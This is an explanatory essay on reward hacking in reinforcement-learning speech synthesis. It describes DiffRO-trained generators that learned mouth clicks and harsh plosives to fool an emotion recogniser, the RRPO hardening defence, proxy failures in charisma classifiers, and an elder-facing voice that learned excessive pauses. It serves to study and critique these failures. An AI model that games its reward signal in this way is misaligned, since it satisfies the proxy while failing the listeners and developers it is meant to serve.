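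A recogniser's dependence on words is mostly harmless during training, because the text is usually fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general argument that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. If the words of a sentence add 0.2 to the anger score of every clip, GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's average. i-ETTS had no such correction, so a set of easy sentences could get a high reward whatever the voice sounded like. Even GRPO works less well when the words push every clip close to the maximum score. The real differences between the voices then almost disappear from the scores, and GRPO magnifies the differences that remain, which come mostly from the recogniser's quirks.

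The easiest errors to exploit involve sounds that a generator can add to any sentence, such as clicks, harsh consonants, long pauses and laughter. These sounds take few tokens and may raise the score every time. They work even better on an overconfident recogniser, because a single cue can raise the target emotion's probability almost to one. Wang and colleagues hardened their recogniser against such artefacts. A second recogniser is a less useful check if it learned from the same recordings and makes the same mistakes.

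The small set of labels leads to a subtler kind of gaming. A recogniser that separates happy from sad, angry and neutral speech gives its highest scores to speech that is hardest to confuse with the other three. For happiness this may be a high, fast, bouncy voice, even when the sentence calls for quiet contentment. Such a voice contains no artefact, and listeners may well agree that it sounds happy. They would notice the problem only if they heard many sentences in the same tone or were asked whether the tone suited the words.

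## What happened when a speech model could follow the recogniser's gradient?

GRPO and DPO treat the recogniser as a black box, whereas DiffRO passes the recogniser's gradient back through the speech tokens into the generator's parameters. Alibaba's speech team first described DiffRO in the CosyVoice 3 report of May 2025, and Gao and colleagues published a separate paper on it in July. In December, Wang and colleagues, who include two of the three DiffRO authors, reported that a generator trained this way had learned to fool the recogniser with mouth clicks and harsh consonants. Their remedy, Robust Reward Policy Optimization (RRPO), keeps DiffRO but makes the recogniser harder to fool. The gaming they reported is the best-documented case involving an emotion reward in speech, although much of the evidence depends on one listening test.

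### A recogniser that reads tokens

An ordinary emotion recogniser takes sound as input, so to use its gradient a developer would have to trace the effect of each change back through the vocoder and the renderer. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a reward model that takes the token string as input. They built it from SenseVoice, a speech recognition model, by replacing the layers that process sound with an embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. They gave the model a separate output for each of several tasks, including transcription, emotion, sound quality, and the speaker's age and gender.

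The training data came to more than 13,000 hours of speech, too much to label by hand, so existing models supplied the labels. The emotion labels came from emotion2vec, and the reward model therefore learned to imitate another recogniser. On the IEMOCAP recordings, the reward model was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a reference system that Gao and colleagues cite. It did better than the reference models on sound quality, age and gender. Gao and colleagues concluded that the tokens carry enough information about emotion to train a generator on them.

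For a text $Y$ and a requested emotion $E$, the reward for a generated token string $\tilde U$ is

$$R = \log P_{\text{emo}}(E \mid \tilde U) + \log P_{\text{ASR}}(Y \mid \tilde U).$$

The first term rises as the reward model becomes more confident of the requested emotion. The second is meant to keep the speech intelligible, and rises as the model becomes more confident that the tokens contain the right words.

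### Drawing a token without losing the gradient

The generator draws each token at random from its probabilities, and this step is still an obstacle because it has no useful gradient. If a token's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.301, the draw almost always produces the same token, so the reward doesn't change. The pass-or-fail count in i-ETTS had the same problem.

DiffRO gets round it with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. For each code $k$ with probability $p_k$, the computer generates a random number $g_k$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the logarithm of the probability:

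$$z_k = \log p_k + g_k.$$

The code with the largest $z_k$ wins. The Gumbel distribution has the convenient property that code $k$ then wins with probability exactly $p_k$, so this is just another way of making the same draw. But all the randomness now sits in $g_k$, and the rest is ordinary arithmetic with a slope. A softmax then replaces the abrupt choice of a winner with a set of weights:

$$y_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

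The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the code with the largest $z$. Suppose three codes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. The values of $z$ are then −0.31, 0.30 and −2.60, so the second code has the largest. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03. At τ = 0.5 they are 0.23, 0.77 and 0.002, which is closer to choosing the second code alone.

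The reward model has to read real tokens, not blends. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, specify the "hard" form of the technique, in which the reward model receives only the winning code, while the backward calculation uses the slopes of the soft weights. The update then follows from the chain rule, as Wang and colleagues write it (with $\tilde U$ for the token string):

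$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde U}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde U}{\partial \theta}.$$

The left factor describes how the reward changes with the tokens, and the right factor describes how the tokens change with the generator's parameters θ.

### What the gradient reveals

The difference from sampling becomes clear one token at a time. Let $r_k$ be the slope of the reward with respect to the weight of code $k$. Differentiating the softmax gives the push that the update exerts on that code's log-probability:

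$$\frac{y_k}{\tau}\Big(r_k - \sum_j y_j r_j\Big).$$

Suppose the third code in the example produces a click that the reward model wrongly scores as happy, so its slope is 2 and the other two slopes are zero. The push on the third code is then about +0.07, and the pushes on the other two are negative. The generator becomes more likely to click, even though this clip contained no click.

Unlike training on the recogniser's gradient, GRPO can only reinforce sounds that occur in the clips it has drawn. Gao and colleagues used 16 prompts with eight clips each, or 128 clips per training step. At that rate, a sound that occurs in one clip in a million would probably not turn up once in 1,000 steps. GRPO can still reach unusual sounds in stages, if the sounds in between also score well. It also gets less feedback. GRPO gets one number for a whole clip, whereas for a four-second sentence in CosyVoice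 3 the gradient contains a slope for each of 6,561 codes at each of 100 positions, or 656,100 numbers.

Two things limit this advantage. The push is proportional to $y_k$, so a rare code gets only a small push each time, though it may get one in every clip. A higher temperature makes these pushes larger. At τ = 2, where Nie and colleagues start training their related system HPRO, a code that is 10,000 times less likely than another has a weight only 100 times smaller, ignoring the random numbers. The slopes are also only estimates, because they describe the effect of a tiny change, and a neural network may respond quite differently when one token fully replaces another.

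Wang and colleagues attribute the danger to the gradient's efficiency. They argue that sampling methods only estimate which direction improves the reward, whereas DiffRO supplies both the direction and the size of the change, so any flaw in the reward model quickly becomes a flaw in the voice. This is plausible, but they did not train a second generator on the same emotion recogniser with GRPO, a sampling method, so their experiment can't show how much of the gaming is due to the gradient.

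The closest comparison used a reward for correct pronunciation. Gao and colleagues trained CosyVoice 2 with each method and measured word errors and how closely the voice matched the target speaker's.

| Training | Errors, Chinese | Errors, English | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Speaker similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28% | 6.07% | 77.6 | 70.9 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 5.69% | 77.0 | 70.0 |
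| GRPO | 3.71% | 5.97% | 77.3 | 70.3 |

DiffRO reduced errors more than GRPO but lowered speaker similarity slightly more, as one would expect if it optimises harder. It was also more stable, as GRPO's results deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps while DiffRO's held up. Learning from sampled token strings, as GRPO does, can also go wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* used such strings too, and reports that a sharper reward made its generator more likely to break off speech early.

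DiffRO's stability in this experiment may not carry over to rewards from an emotion recogniser. To score well with a speech recogniser, the generator has to produce a whole sequence of words in the right order, and a click can't substitute for that. An emotion recogniser chooses one of a few labels for the whole clip, so a single sound may be enough to get a high score.

### The emotion results

For the emotion experiment, Gao and colleagues took 10,000 texts from the internet, nine in ten of them in Chinese or English, and put an instruction naming the emotion before each one. This stage used no recordings with emotion labels, so anything the generator learned about emotion from it came from the reward model. They then tested the generator on 50 clips for each emotion in each language. The table gives the share of those clips that emotion2vec assigned to the requested emotion.

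| Requested emotion | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 92% | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| Sad | 52% | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Angry | 76% | 84% | 80% | 92% |

The largest gain was for sad speech in Chinese, from 26 of 50 clips to 38. Across all six groups the total rose from 232 of 300 clips to 270, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But emotion2vec, which scored the clips, had also supplied the labels for the reward model, so the test favoured the trained model. Gao and colleagues report no listener ratings.

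The gains in CosyVoice 3 were less even. On sentences unrelated to the emotion, the training that took happy speech to 98% raised angry speech from 48% to 68%, and sad speech only from 44% to 50%. Du and colleagues wrote that "hacking" persisted in DiffRO, because the model focuses on the target rewards and may neglect everything else. As evidence, they reported that speaker similarity fell slightly after training for pronunciation. They suggested adding speaker similarity to the reward, but expected this could raise the error rate.

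Adding rewards for emotion and other attributes made the speech less intelligible, as measured by word error rate, than rewarding pronunciation alone. In a version of CosyVoice 2 fine-tuned on five speakers, DiffRO with only the pronunciation reward cut the English word error rate from 4.26% to 2.57%, while the full set of rewards cut it to 3.43%. The difference was larger in Japanese, where the rate was 8.38% with the pronunciation reward alone and 14.8% with the full set. Gao and colleagues explain that the additional rewards make the tokens carry information that a speech recogniser doesn't use. The pronunciation itself may also have become worse, but only listeners could have judged whether it had.

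### Laughter, sobs and breaths

The sounds that the generator added on its own are harder to classify. One example in the DiffRO paper is a sentence about a quiet new neighbourhood library that is popular with residents. Nothing in it calls for laughter, but the voice laughs when given one emotion and takes an audible breath when given another. Gao and colleagues present this as an intriguing finding and a sign that the system had learned to convey emotion.

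There is a good case for that reading. People do laugh when they are happy and sob when they are sad, so a recogniser that has learned this from human speech isn't making a mistake. A listener would also infer happiness from a laugh, but could infer nothing about the speaker's mood from a click. The generator could probably already make these sounds, since its original training speech likely contained laughter and breathing.

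But a laugh is also a shortcut. It takes only a few tokens, fits almost any sentence, and can leave little training signal for improving the rest of the voice. If the reward is $\log p$, where $p$ is the recogniser's probability for the target emotion, its gradient with respect to the recogniser's raw score for that emotion is $1 - p$. If a laugh alone raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.98, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Any further signal about melody or rhythm is then 25 times weaker, and the voice could stay flat apart from the laugh.

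It also matters whether the user asked for the sound. CosyVoice 3 lets users mark where in the text they want laughter or breath. For users who rely on these markers, a laugh they didn't mark is an error, however natural it sounds.

Researchers could help settle the question by cutting the laugh out of each clip and asking listeners whether the remaining speech still sounds happy. They could also compare how often the generator produces laughter with how often actors laugh when reading the same sentences happily. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report such a test or say how common the sounds were. On present evidence, the laughter is best described as real expression that the generator may use too often.

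### Bad quality that nobody could hear

A smaller experiment in the DiffRO paper shows more clearly how a reward on tokens can fail. Gao and colleagues tried to control sound quality by rewarding the generator for tokens that the reward model rated at a chosen level from 1 to 5. Asking for poor quality is a good test because success should be easy to hear, even though it makes no sense in a product.

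The evaluation used three scores. The reward model scored the generator's tokens, and DNSMOS, an automatic quality predictor, scored the finished audio. The audio was then converted back into tokens, which the reward model also scored.

| Target | Generated tokens | Finished audio | Audio converted back to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
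| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

When the reward's target was 2, the generator met it almost exactly. The rating of its tokens fell by 1.62 points, but the rating of the finished audio fell by only 0.07, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

Some of the gap might come from the predictor and the reward model using different scales. The last column avoids this problem because the same reward model rated both sets of tokens. Only 0.41 of the 1.62 points remained after the tokens were converted to sound and back. Conversion alone can't explain the loss, since it changed the rating by just 0.06 when there was no target.

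Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the later stages of the system. The language model learned to produce noisy tokens, but the renderer and vocoder, trained on clean recordings, removed the noise. They report that control of the speaker's age and gender deteriorated even more, because the renderer adds most of the information about the speaker.

The generator had satisfied the reward in its tokens, which listeners never hear. The effect here was harmless, and even welcome, but with emotion the same gap between tokens and audio could leave a voice that the reward model scores as sad and that sounds neutral. The emotion gains can't have been confined to the tokens, because emotion2vec scored the finished audio and still showed large gains. Some of the improvement in the reward could still have been lost when the tokens were converted to audio. Gao and colleagues could have measured this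 loss by converting the emotional clips back into tokens too, but they report no such check.

### Clicks and harsh plosives

The renderer does not remove everything. The mouth clicks and harsh plosives that Wang and colleagues reported were audible in the finished voice. Plosives are consonants such as p, t and k, made with a small burst of air.

The researchers don't explain why clicks would raise the reward model's emotion score. Sharp bursts may accompany angry or excited speech in the training data, and the model may have learned to detect the bursts instead of the emotion. The researchers also don't report how many clicks there were or compare a clip's reward with and without them. The evidence linking the clicks to the score is therefore the researchers' own listening and the pattern of the listeners' ratings.

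To make the reward model harder to game, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one male speaker, which people had labelled as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. The data set was small enough that the model might memorise its peculiarities, so they added three regularisers, techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

**Label smoothing** addresses overconfidence. The usual target for a happy clip is 1 for happy and 0 for every other emotion. Label smoothing replaces it with

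$$y'_k = (1-\epsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of emotions and ε is 0.1. With five emotions, the target becomes 0.92 for happy and 0.02 for each of the others. A model that gives happy a probability of 0.92 and divides the rest equally has a loss of 0.39. If it raises the probability to 0.999, the loss goes up to 0.66, so the model has a reason not to be too sure.

Hardening the recogniser may also have changed the reward. Wang and colleagues define the generator's reward as the negative of the complete hardened loss. If they applied that definition as written, the reward peaks when the target emotion has a probability of 0.92 and falls beyond it, whereas the original DiffRO reward always rises with that probability. Some of RRPO's benefit could then come from a reward that no longer encourages extremes, rather than from a recogniser that is harder to fool.

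**Energy-adaptive mixup** is meant to smooth the boundaries between emotions, so that a small change in the input can't flip the label. For each clip $i$, the procedure picks another clip $j$ at random, cuts out a segment of up to half the length of clip $i$, and adds it to clip $i$ at a random position. It first scales the segment to an energy of

$$E'_j = \frac{E_i}{10^{\,r/10}},$$

where $E_i$ is the average energy of the part of clip $i$ that it will overlap and $r$ is a randomly chosen difference in decibels. At 10 decibels, the added segment has a tenth of the energy. The mixed clip counts partly as an example of each emotion:

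$$\ell = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{added}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{own}}$ is the loss against the smoothed label of clip $i$, $\ell_{\text{added}}$ is the loss against that of clip $j$, and λ is a weight that depends on the relative length and energy of the added segment. The emotion loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}$, is the average of $\ell$ over a batch of clips. For example, if a quiet piece of a sad clip is added to a happy one and λ is 0.05, the combined target is 0.875 for happy, 0.065 for sad and 0.02 for each of the rest.

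Such examples could teach the model that a brief sound should have little influence on its prediction, which a defence against clicks requires. However, the segments come from real speech, so the training examples will contain few clicks unless the recordings already do. The meaning of "energy" is also unclear. Wang and colleagues apply the mixing to "low-level acoustic features", but they say that their model follows the DiffRO design, which takes tokens as input. If the features are the numbers that represent the tokens, their average square does not measure loudness.

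**Adversarial training** prepares the model for deliberately misleading changes. At each step it computes the small change that would increase the loss most and adds it to the internal representation $h'$ of the clip:

$$\delta = \epsilon_{\text{adv}}\,\frac{\nabla_{h'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}}{\lVert\nabla_{h'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}\rVert_2}, \qquad h'_{\text{adv}} = h' + \delta.$$

Dividing by the length of the gradient keeps only its direction, and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$, which is 0.5, sets the size. If the representation had only two numbers and the gradient were (3, 4), its length would be 5 and the change would be (0.3, 0.4). The model then has to classify the altered version correctly as well. Its total loss is

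$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ser}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

with α at 0.5.

This comes closest to DiffRO's attack, since both follow a gradient. But the defence trains against a single step of fixed size, taken inside the model and starting from human speech. The generator takes many steps, changes the tokens themselves and can move far from human speech. The protection depends on how far a click shifts the internal representation, and it is not known whether that shift is less than 0.5 or much more.

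### What the listeners heard

The 20 listeners rated 50 utterances from each system in half-point steps, with texts not used in training. All the trained systems started from CosyVoice 2 and used the same 10,000 recordings. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
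| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Wang and colleagues interpret DiffRO's results as a sign of reward hacking, with better emotion scores but a naturalness score "substantially lower" than fine-tuning's. The numbers don't support "substantially". The naturalness intervals overlap, at 3.48 to 3.74 for DiffRO and 3.65 to 3.79 for fine-tuning. The difference is 0.11, with a margin of about 0.15 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, so it could be zero.

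By the same calculation, RRPO's lead over DiffRO in naturalness (0.20, with a margin of 0.16) is probably real, and its lead over fine-tuning in emotional expression (0.26, with a margin of 0.10) is clearer still. Its leads over DiffRO in emotional expression (0.13, with a margin of 0.14) and over fine-tuning in naturalness (0.09, with a margin of 0.11) are smaller than their margins, so they could be due to chance. A clip-by-clip comparison, with the same listeners judging both versions, might give narrower margins, but the paper reports only averages.

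DiffRO's wide margin of error for naturalness may mean that its quality varied more from clip to clip. If Wang and colleagues averaged each utterance's ratings first, the margins imply a standard deviation between utterances of 0.47 for DiffRO and 0.25 for fine-tuning. Artefacts that spoil only some clips would produce that difference. Greater disagreement between listeners could also produce it, if the margins describe variation between people. DiffRO's margin can't come from treating 1,000 ratings as independent, because their standard deviation would have to be 2.1, which is impossible on this scale with an average of 3.61.

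So the test gives good evidence that RRPO's voice was more natural than DiffRO's, but only weak evidence that DiffRO had made the voice less natural. It also covered only one male voice, in one language, at one point in training. The curves for text models in the previous section rose before they fell, and a hardened recogniser might only delay the fall. To find out, the researchers would have to keep training the RRPO voice and have listeners rate it at intervals.

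### What the ablation leaves open

To see which regularisers matter, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. They added the regularisers one at a time and measured how well the reward model recognised emotions in three collections of human speech, one in English and two in Chinese.

| Reward model | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Chinese) | ESD (Chinese) |
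|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| + label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| + energy-adaptive mixup | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| + adversarial training (RRPO) | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

Accuracy rose by 17.3 points on ESD but only 2.0 on IEMOCAP. Wang and colleagues describe the IEMOCAP result as strong generalisation from Mandarin to English, which is generous for so small a gain.

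The table measures accuracy on recordings. Wang and colleagues assume that a model which copes with varied recordings is also harder to exploit, but the rare click in the previous section shows why that need not follow. Their own results also count against the assumption. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on two of the three collections, which they attribute to a known trade-off between generalisation and robustness to attack. If the two can move in opposite directions, accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. A direct test would train a generator on each of the four reward models and ask listeners to rate all four voices. The paper does this only for the DiffRO and RRPO models.

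The table also seems to lack a row for a model fine-tuned on the 10,000 human-labelled recordings without any regulariser. The hardened model differs from the original in having both the new recordings and the regularisers, so their effects can't be separated without that row. The row labelled "DiffRO" is probably not that model. Its 66.0% on IEMOCAP is exactly the figure that Gao and colleagues had published for their original reward model, which had never seen the new recordings, and fine-tuning would be unlikely to leave the figure unchanged to the decimal.

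If so, the step to "+ label smoothing" combines the human labels, the new speaker's voice and the smoothing, and it is impossible to tell which of them produced the 8.4 points on ESD. The two later steps each add one technique to a model that already had the recordings, so mixup's 9.5 points on ESD look like a real effect of mixup.

The listening test has the same gap. RRPO's reward model had learned from human labels of the same speaker whose voice was being trained, while DiffRO's had apparently learned only from another model's labels of other people's speech. Fine-tuning a reward model on the human labels, without any hardening, might have removed many of the clicks. The experiment supports RRPO as a whole, but it doesn't show that the regularisers protected the voice.

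### Since then

Outside researchers have had difficulty checking the result. Nie and colleagues noted in 2026 that no official code for DiffRO was public, so they simulated the method for their own comparison. They also argue that RRPO makes the reward more reliable but does not address a root of the problem, which is that words and emotion share the same tokens, so pushing for stronger emotion can damage the words.

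Developers at Alibaba still use DiffRO, but more cautiously. When Gao and colleagues simply added it to GRPO, the English word error rate rose to 6.24%, above the untrained system's 6.07%. Some sampled token strings repeated themselves endlessly, and following the gradient from these strings made the model worse. When they applied the gradient only to clips that scored above their group's average, the error rate fell to 5.40%.

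*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (July 2026) adopts nearly the same filter. Its reward for the language model covers correct words, length, variety between clips, and the timing of speech and pauses, with dialect added later, but includes no score from an emotion recogniser. In the first phase of this training, its developers also left out examples with style instructions to avoid optimising qualities that the reward didn't measure. Even so, they found that pushing the error rate lower consistently made the voice less natural and less expressive, so they accepted a somewhat higher error rate.

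## Does the same happen with charisma and other speaking styles?

Nobody appears to have published a speech generator trained by reinforcement learning against a charisma classifier, although researchers have studied the charismatic voice for two decades and several teams have built software that scores it. Researchers in Hong Kong have run the equivalent experiment on another speaking style, the slow speech that health professionals use with older people. Their generator learned to insert long pauses, and older listeners disliked the result.

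### How researchers measure a charismatic voice

Charisma is the ability to influence people through personal qualities instead of formal power. No instrument measures it directly, so researchers ask listeners to rate recordings. For *Acoustic/Prosodic and Lexical Correlates of Charismatic Speech* (2005), Rosenberg and Hirschberg played eight Americans 45 clips of candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination. After each clip, the listeners rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with 26 statements, including that the speaker was charismatic. Higher pitch, more varied pitch and faster speech were all associated with higher charisma ratings.

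Several things that have little to do with delivery also raised charisma ratings. Listeners rated longer clips higher than shorter ones, campaign speeches higher than interviews, and speakers they recognised higher than those they didn't (3.28 on average, against 2.99). Software trained on such ratings could learn to reward length, type of speech and familiarity too. Rosenberg and Hirschberg already saw uses for charismatic synthetic voices in advertising and political phone calls.

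Most of the acoustic measurements concern pitch, loudness or rhythm. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and researchers often express its range in semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano. Rhythm covers the pace of speech and its pauses. In *What Makes a Speaker Charismatic?* (2020), Yang, Huynh and colleagues collected online ratings from 97 people for 60 clips, half of which featured women. Louder, higher and faster voices with more varied pitch again got higher ratings, but average loudness was related to ratings only for women, and average pitch and pace only for men. The strongest correlation, 0.57, was between pitch variation and charisma in male speakers, where pitch variation accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings (0.57² = 0.32).

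### How far listeners disagree

Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random rating gives 0. For charisma alpha was 0.296, so the raters disagreed about 70% as much as they would have by chance. Earlier studies had found values between 0.22 and 0.31. Agreement was higher for liveliness (0.389) and much lower for trustworthiness (0.153).

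Averaging removes much of this noise. If alpha is roughly the correlation between two people's ratings of the same clips, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}.$$

With 17 raters per clip, about the number in this study, that comes to 0.88. A classifier can therefore learn a group's average opinion quite well, though it will often be wrong about an individual member's opinion.

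Average ratings can also hide differences in taste between groups. Physics Today's *control of vocal frequency is the key to charismatic speaking* describes an experiment in which 250 volunteers judged altered recordings of male politicians. French listeners preferred moderate pitch, while Italian listeners preferred lower voices. Biadsy, Rosenberg and colleagues compared American, Palestinian and Swedish ratings of political speech. Strangert and Gustafson note in *What Makes a Good Speaker?* that faster speech in that study went with higher charisma ratings for some combinations of rater and language and lower ratings for others. A generator trained on the pooled average could learn a pace that suits no group well.

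### Classifiers trained on ratings

Katz-Navon, Aharonson and Malachi (2025) trained a classifier of lecturers' charisma in *The Charismatic Lecturer's Voice*. They took three-minute clips of 200 American lecturers from YouTube, half of them women, and had 900 students rate five clips each on two charisma questionnaires. Software computed 19 statistics (such as the average, the maximum and the spread) for each of pitch, loudness and rhythm, giving 57 numbers per clip. From these numbers a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, predicted whether the lecturer's charisma was low, medium or high. Each tree sorts clips by a series of thresholds, for example on the range of loudness, and the forest's prediction is the most common result among its trees.

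The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of lecturer's sex, listener's sex and questionnaire. Accuracy on lecturers outside the training data ranged from 65% to 95%. When men rated women, accuracy was 95% for a questionnaire about influence and affability, but 65% for one about trust, power and self-sacrifice. The same students rated the same voices on both, so how well a voice predicts charisma depends heavily on how the questionnaire defines it.

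The high figures also need careful interpretation because the students favoured the middle of the scale. If 70% of lecturers fell into the medium group, a model that always answered "medium" would be right 70% of the time. Katz-Navon and colleagues tried to offset the imbalance by adding artificial examples of the rarer groups to the training data. They also report high consistency, but they calculated it across the items of each questionnaire. It shows that students who found a lecturer influential also tended to find that lecturer likeable, not that different students agreed about the lecturer.

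*Advancing higher-education practice by analyzing and training students' vocal charisma* (Niebuhr, 2021) describes PASCAL, a commercial-style scoring system that Niebuhr helped to develop. It measures 16 features of a voice, scores each on a scale specific to men or women, and adds up the weighted scores. The final score is a percentile, so a speaker who scores 35 did better than 35% of the comparison group. The weights are based on more than 500,000 listener ratings from experiments that raised or lowered features in small steps, alone and in combination. Such experiments can show at what point changing a feature further stops helping, which is an advantage over training on existing recordings.

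Among 82 engineering students, PASCAL scores from a short self-introduction correlated at 0.51 with later oral exam results. Niebuhr, who reports the result, links to a conflict-of-interest statement. The students were also not trying to raise their scores. The software gives learners colour-coded feedback while they speak, so they can already practise raising their scores. Niebuhr doesn't report whether any of them learned to score higher by speaking in ways that worked less well on their audience.

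A classifier may also work well for reasons that have nothing to do with the speaker. *Are You TED Talk Material?* (Tsai, 2015) trained one to tell popular TED talks from university lectures, a rough stand-in for recognising good public speaking. When it was set to mistake talks for lectures at the same rate as lectures for talks, its error rate was 9.5% with all the measurements and 27.6% with pitch and timing alone. The loudness of stretches without vocal-fold vibration was enough to reach 9.8%. These stretches include silences, some consonants and, as Tsai notes, the audience's laughter. One of the most useful measurements was the loudness of the quietest moment, which probably reflected the room or the microphone. A generator rewarded by this classifier could improve its score by adding cleaner silences or a burst of laughter between sentences.

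### Does more of a feature keep helping?

Strangert and Gustafson asked 18 students to rate 16 speakers from debates in the Swedish parliament, then altered the recording of the man with the lowest rating. They doubled the spread of his pitch and raised its average by two semitones, cut his slips of the tongue, and sped up his speech, applying these three changes in every combination. Twelve listeners ranked the eight versions, and the change in pitch helped most.

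But his voice had been unusually flat. The middle half of his pitch values covered 2.84 semitones, so doubling the spread would widen that to about 5.7. The median for the 16 speakers was 4.7 and the widest was 8.78. The experiment shows that a flat voice improves when its range becomes normal for a politician, but not what would happen at 12 or 15 semitones.

Yang and colleagues cite a study in which male lecturers sounded more charismatic with a narrow pitch range and slow speech. In *Like, comment, subscribe*, Berger (2024) altered the pitch, pace and pauses of ten professional YouTubers, and also correlated ratings with measurements of their unaltered speech. Charisma seemed to depend mainly on frequent strongly stressed syllables, short pauses with audible breaths, and fast speech in longer phrases. A reward based on lecturers could therefore make a YouTuber sound less charismatic.

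A made-up example shows how a reward can go wrong even when it fits the recordings closely. Suppose that listeners' average rating depends only on the pitch range $x$ in semitones, and peaks at 8:

$$L(x) = 4 - 0.05\,(x-8)^2.$$

The training recordings are spread evenly between 2 and 8 semitones, where a wider range is always better. The straight line that best fits their ratings is

$$C(x) = 1.9 + 0.3x,$$

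and it accounts for 94% of the variation. Any ordinary test on similar recordings would make this scorer look excellent.

| Pitch range (semitones) | Scorer | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 3.55 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 4.00 |
| 11 | 5.2 | 3.55 |
| 14 | 6.1 | 2.20 |

A generator that starts at 5 semitones and follows the scorer will improve until it reaches 8. Beyond that, its score keeps rising while listeners like it less and less. At 14 semitones, they rate it as low as the flattest recording.

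A KL penalty can stop the generator at the right place, but only by luck. Say the generator's clips have pitch ranges that vary normally around their average $m$, with a standard deviation of 1 semitone. Moving the average from 5 to $m$ then costs $\beta(m-5)^2/2$, and the best trade-off between score and penalty is at

$$m = 5 + \frac{0.3}{\beta}.$$

With β at 0.1, the generator stops at 8, which listeners rate highest. With β at 0.05, it stops at 11, where the listeners' rating is back to its starting value, and with β at 0.03, it goes to 15, where the rating is 1.55. The scorer's output doesn't show which β is right, so a developer would need listeners to find it.

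Unlike the straight line, a random forest would give a flat score beyond 8 semitones, because its thresholds all lie within the range of the training recordings. It also has no useful gradient, so DiffRO could not use it directly, although GRPO could. The score would neither reward nor penalise going past 8 semitones, so the generator could still end up there if changes that improved another of the 57 measurements also widened the pitch range.

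### A voice for older listeners

The real experiment has the same structure, with pauses in place of pitch. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) recommends training on listeners' preferences. Older listeners tire quickly when comparing clips, so Han, Chen and colleagues looked for a substitute (*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, 2026). They asked hospital health professionals to record 125 texts in Cantonese twice, once as if speaking to older adults and once in the neutral style of a news broadcast. They used 89 of these pairs for training and the rest for development and testing.

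The reward model learned to tell the two styles apart. A frozen network turns each clip into 128 numbers that describe its prosody, and a small trainable network turns those into a score $r$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(r_{\text{expert}} - r_{\text{neutral}}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the expert clip leads by 2 points and to 0.02 when it leads by 4. The model only has to put the expert version ahead, and it can use any difference that does so. The professionals spoke slowly, and no pair contained an example of speech that was too slow.

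The generator was a Cantonese version of CosyVoice 2. Han and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the professionals' recordings, then trained it with GRPO on groups of four clips. Eight older adults rated how much they liked the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The table also includes both stages of the repair Han and colleagues tried next.

| Voice | Silence | Total length | Syllable errors | Rating |
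|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.43 s | 19.27 s | 13.8% | 3.45 ± 0.18 |
| Generator before training | 3.39 s | 14.52 s | 14.9% | 2.53 ± 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on recordings | 5.42 s | 19.62 s | 9.9% | 3.55 ± 0.14 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 11.51 s | 27.62 s | 11.6% | 2.70 ± 0.23 |
| GRPO, repair stage 1 | 5.95 s | 20.60 s | 8.3% | 3.54 ± 0.14 |
| GRPO, repair stage 2 | 5.36 s | 19.62 s | 7.5% | 3.78 ± 0.16 |

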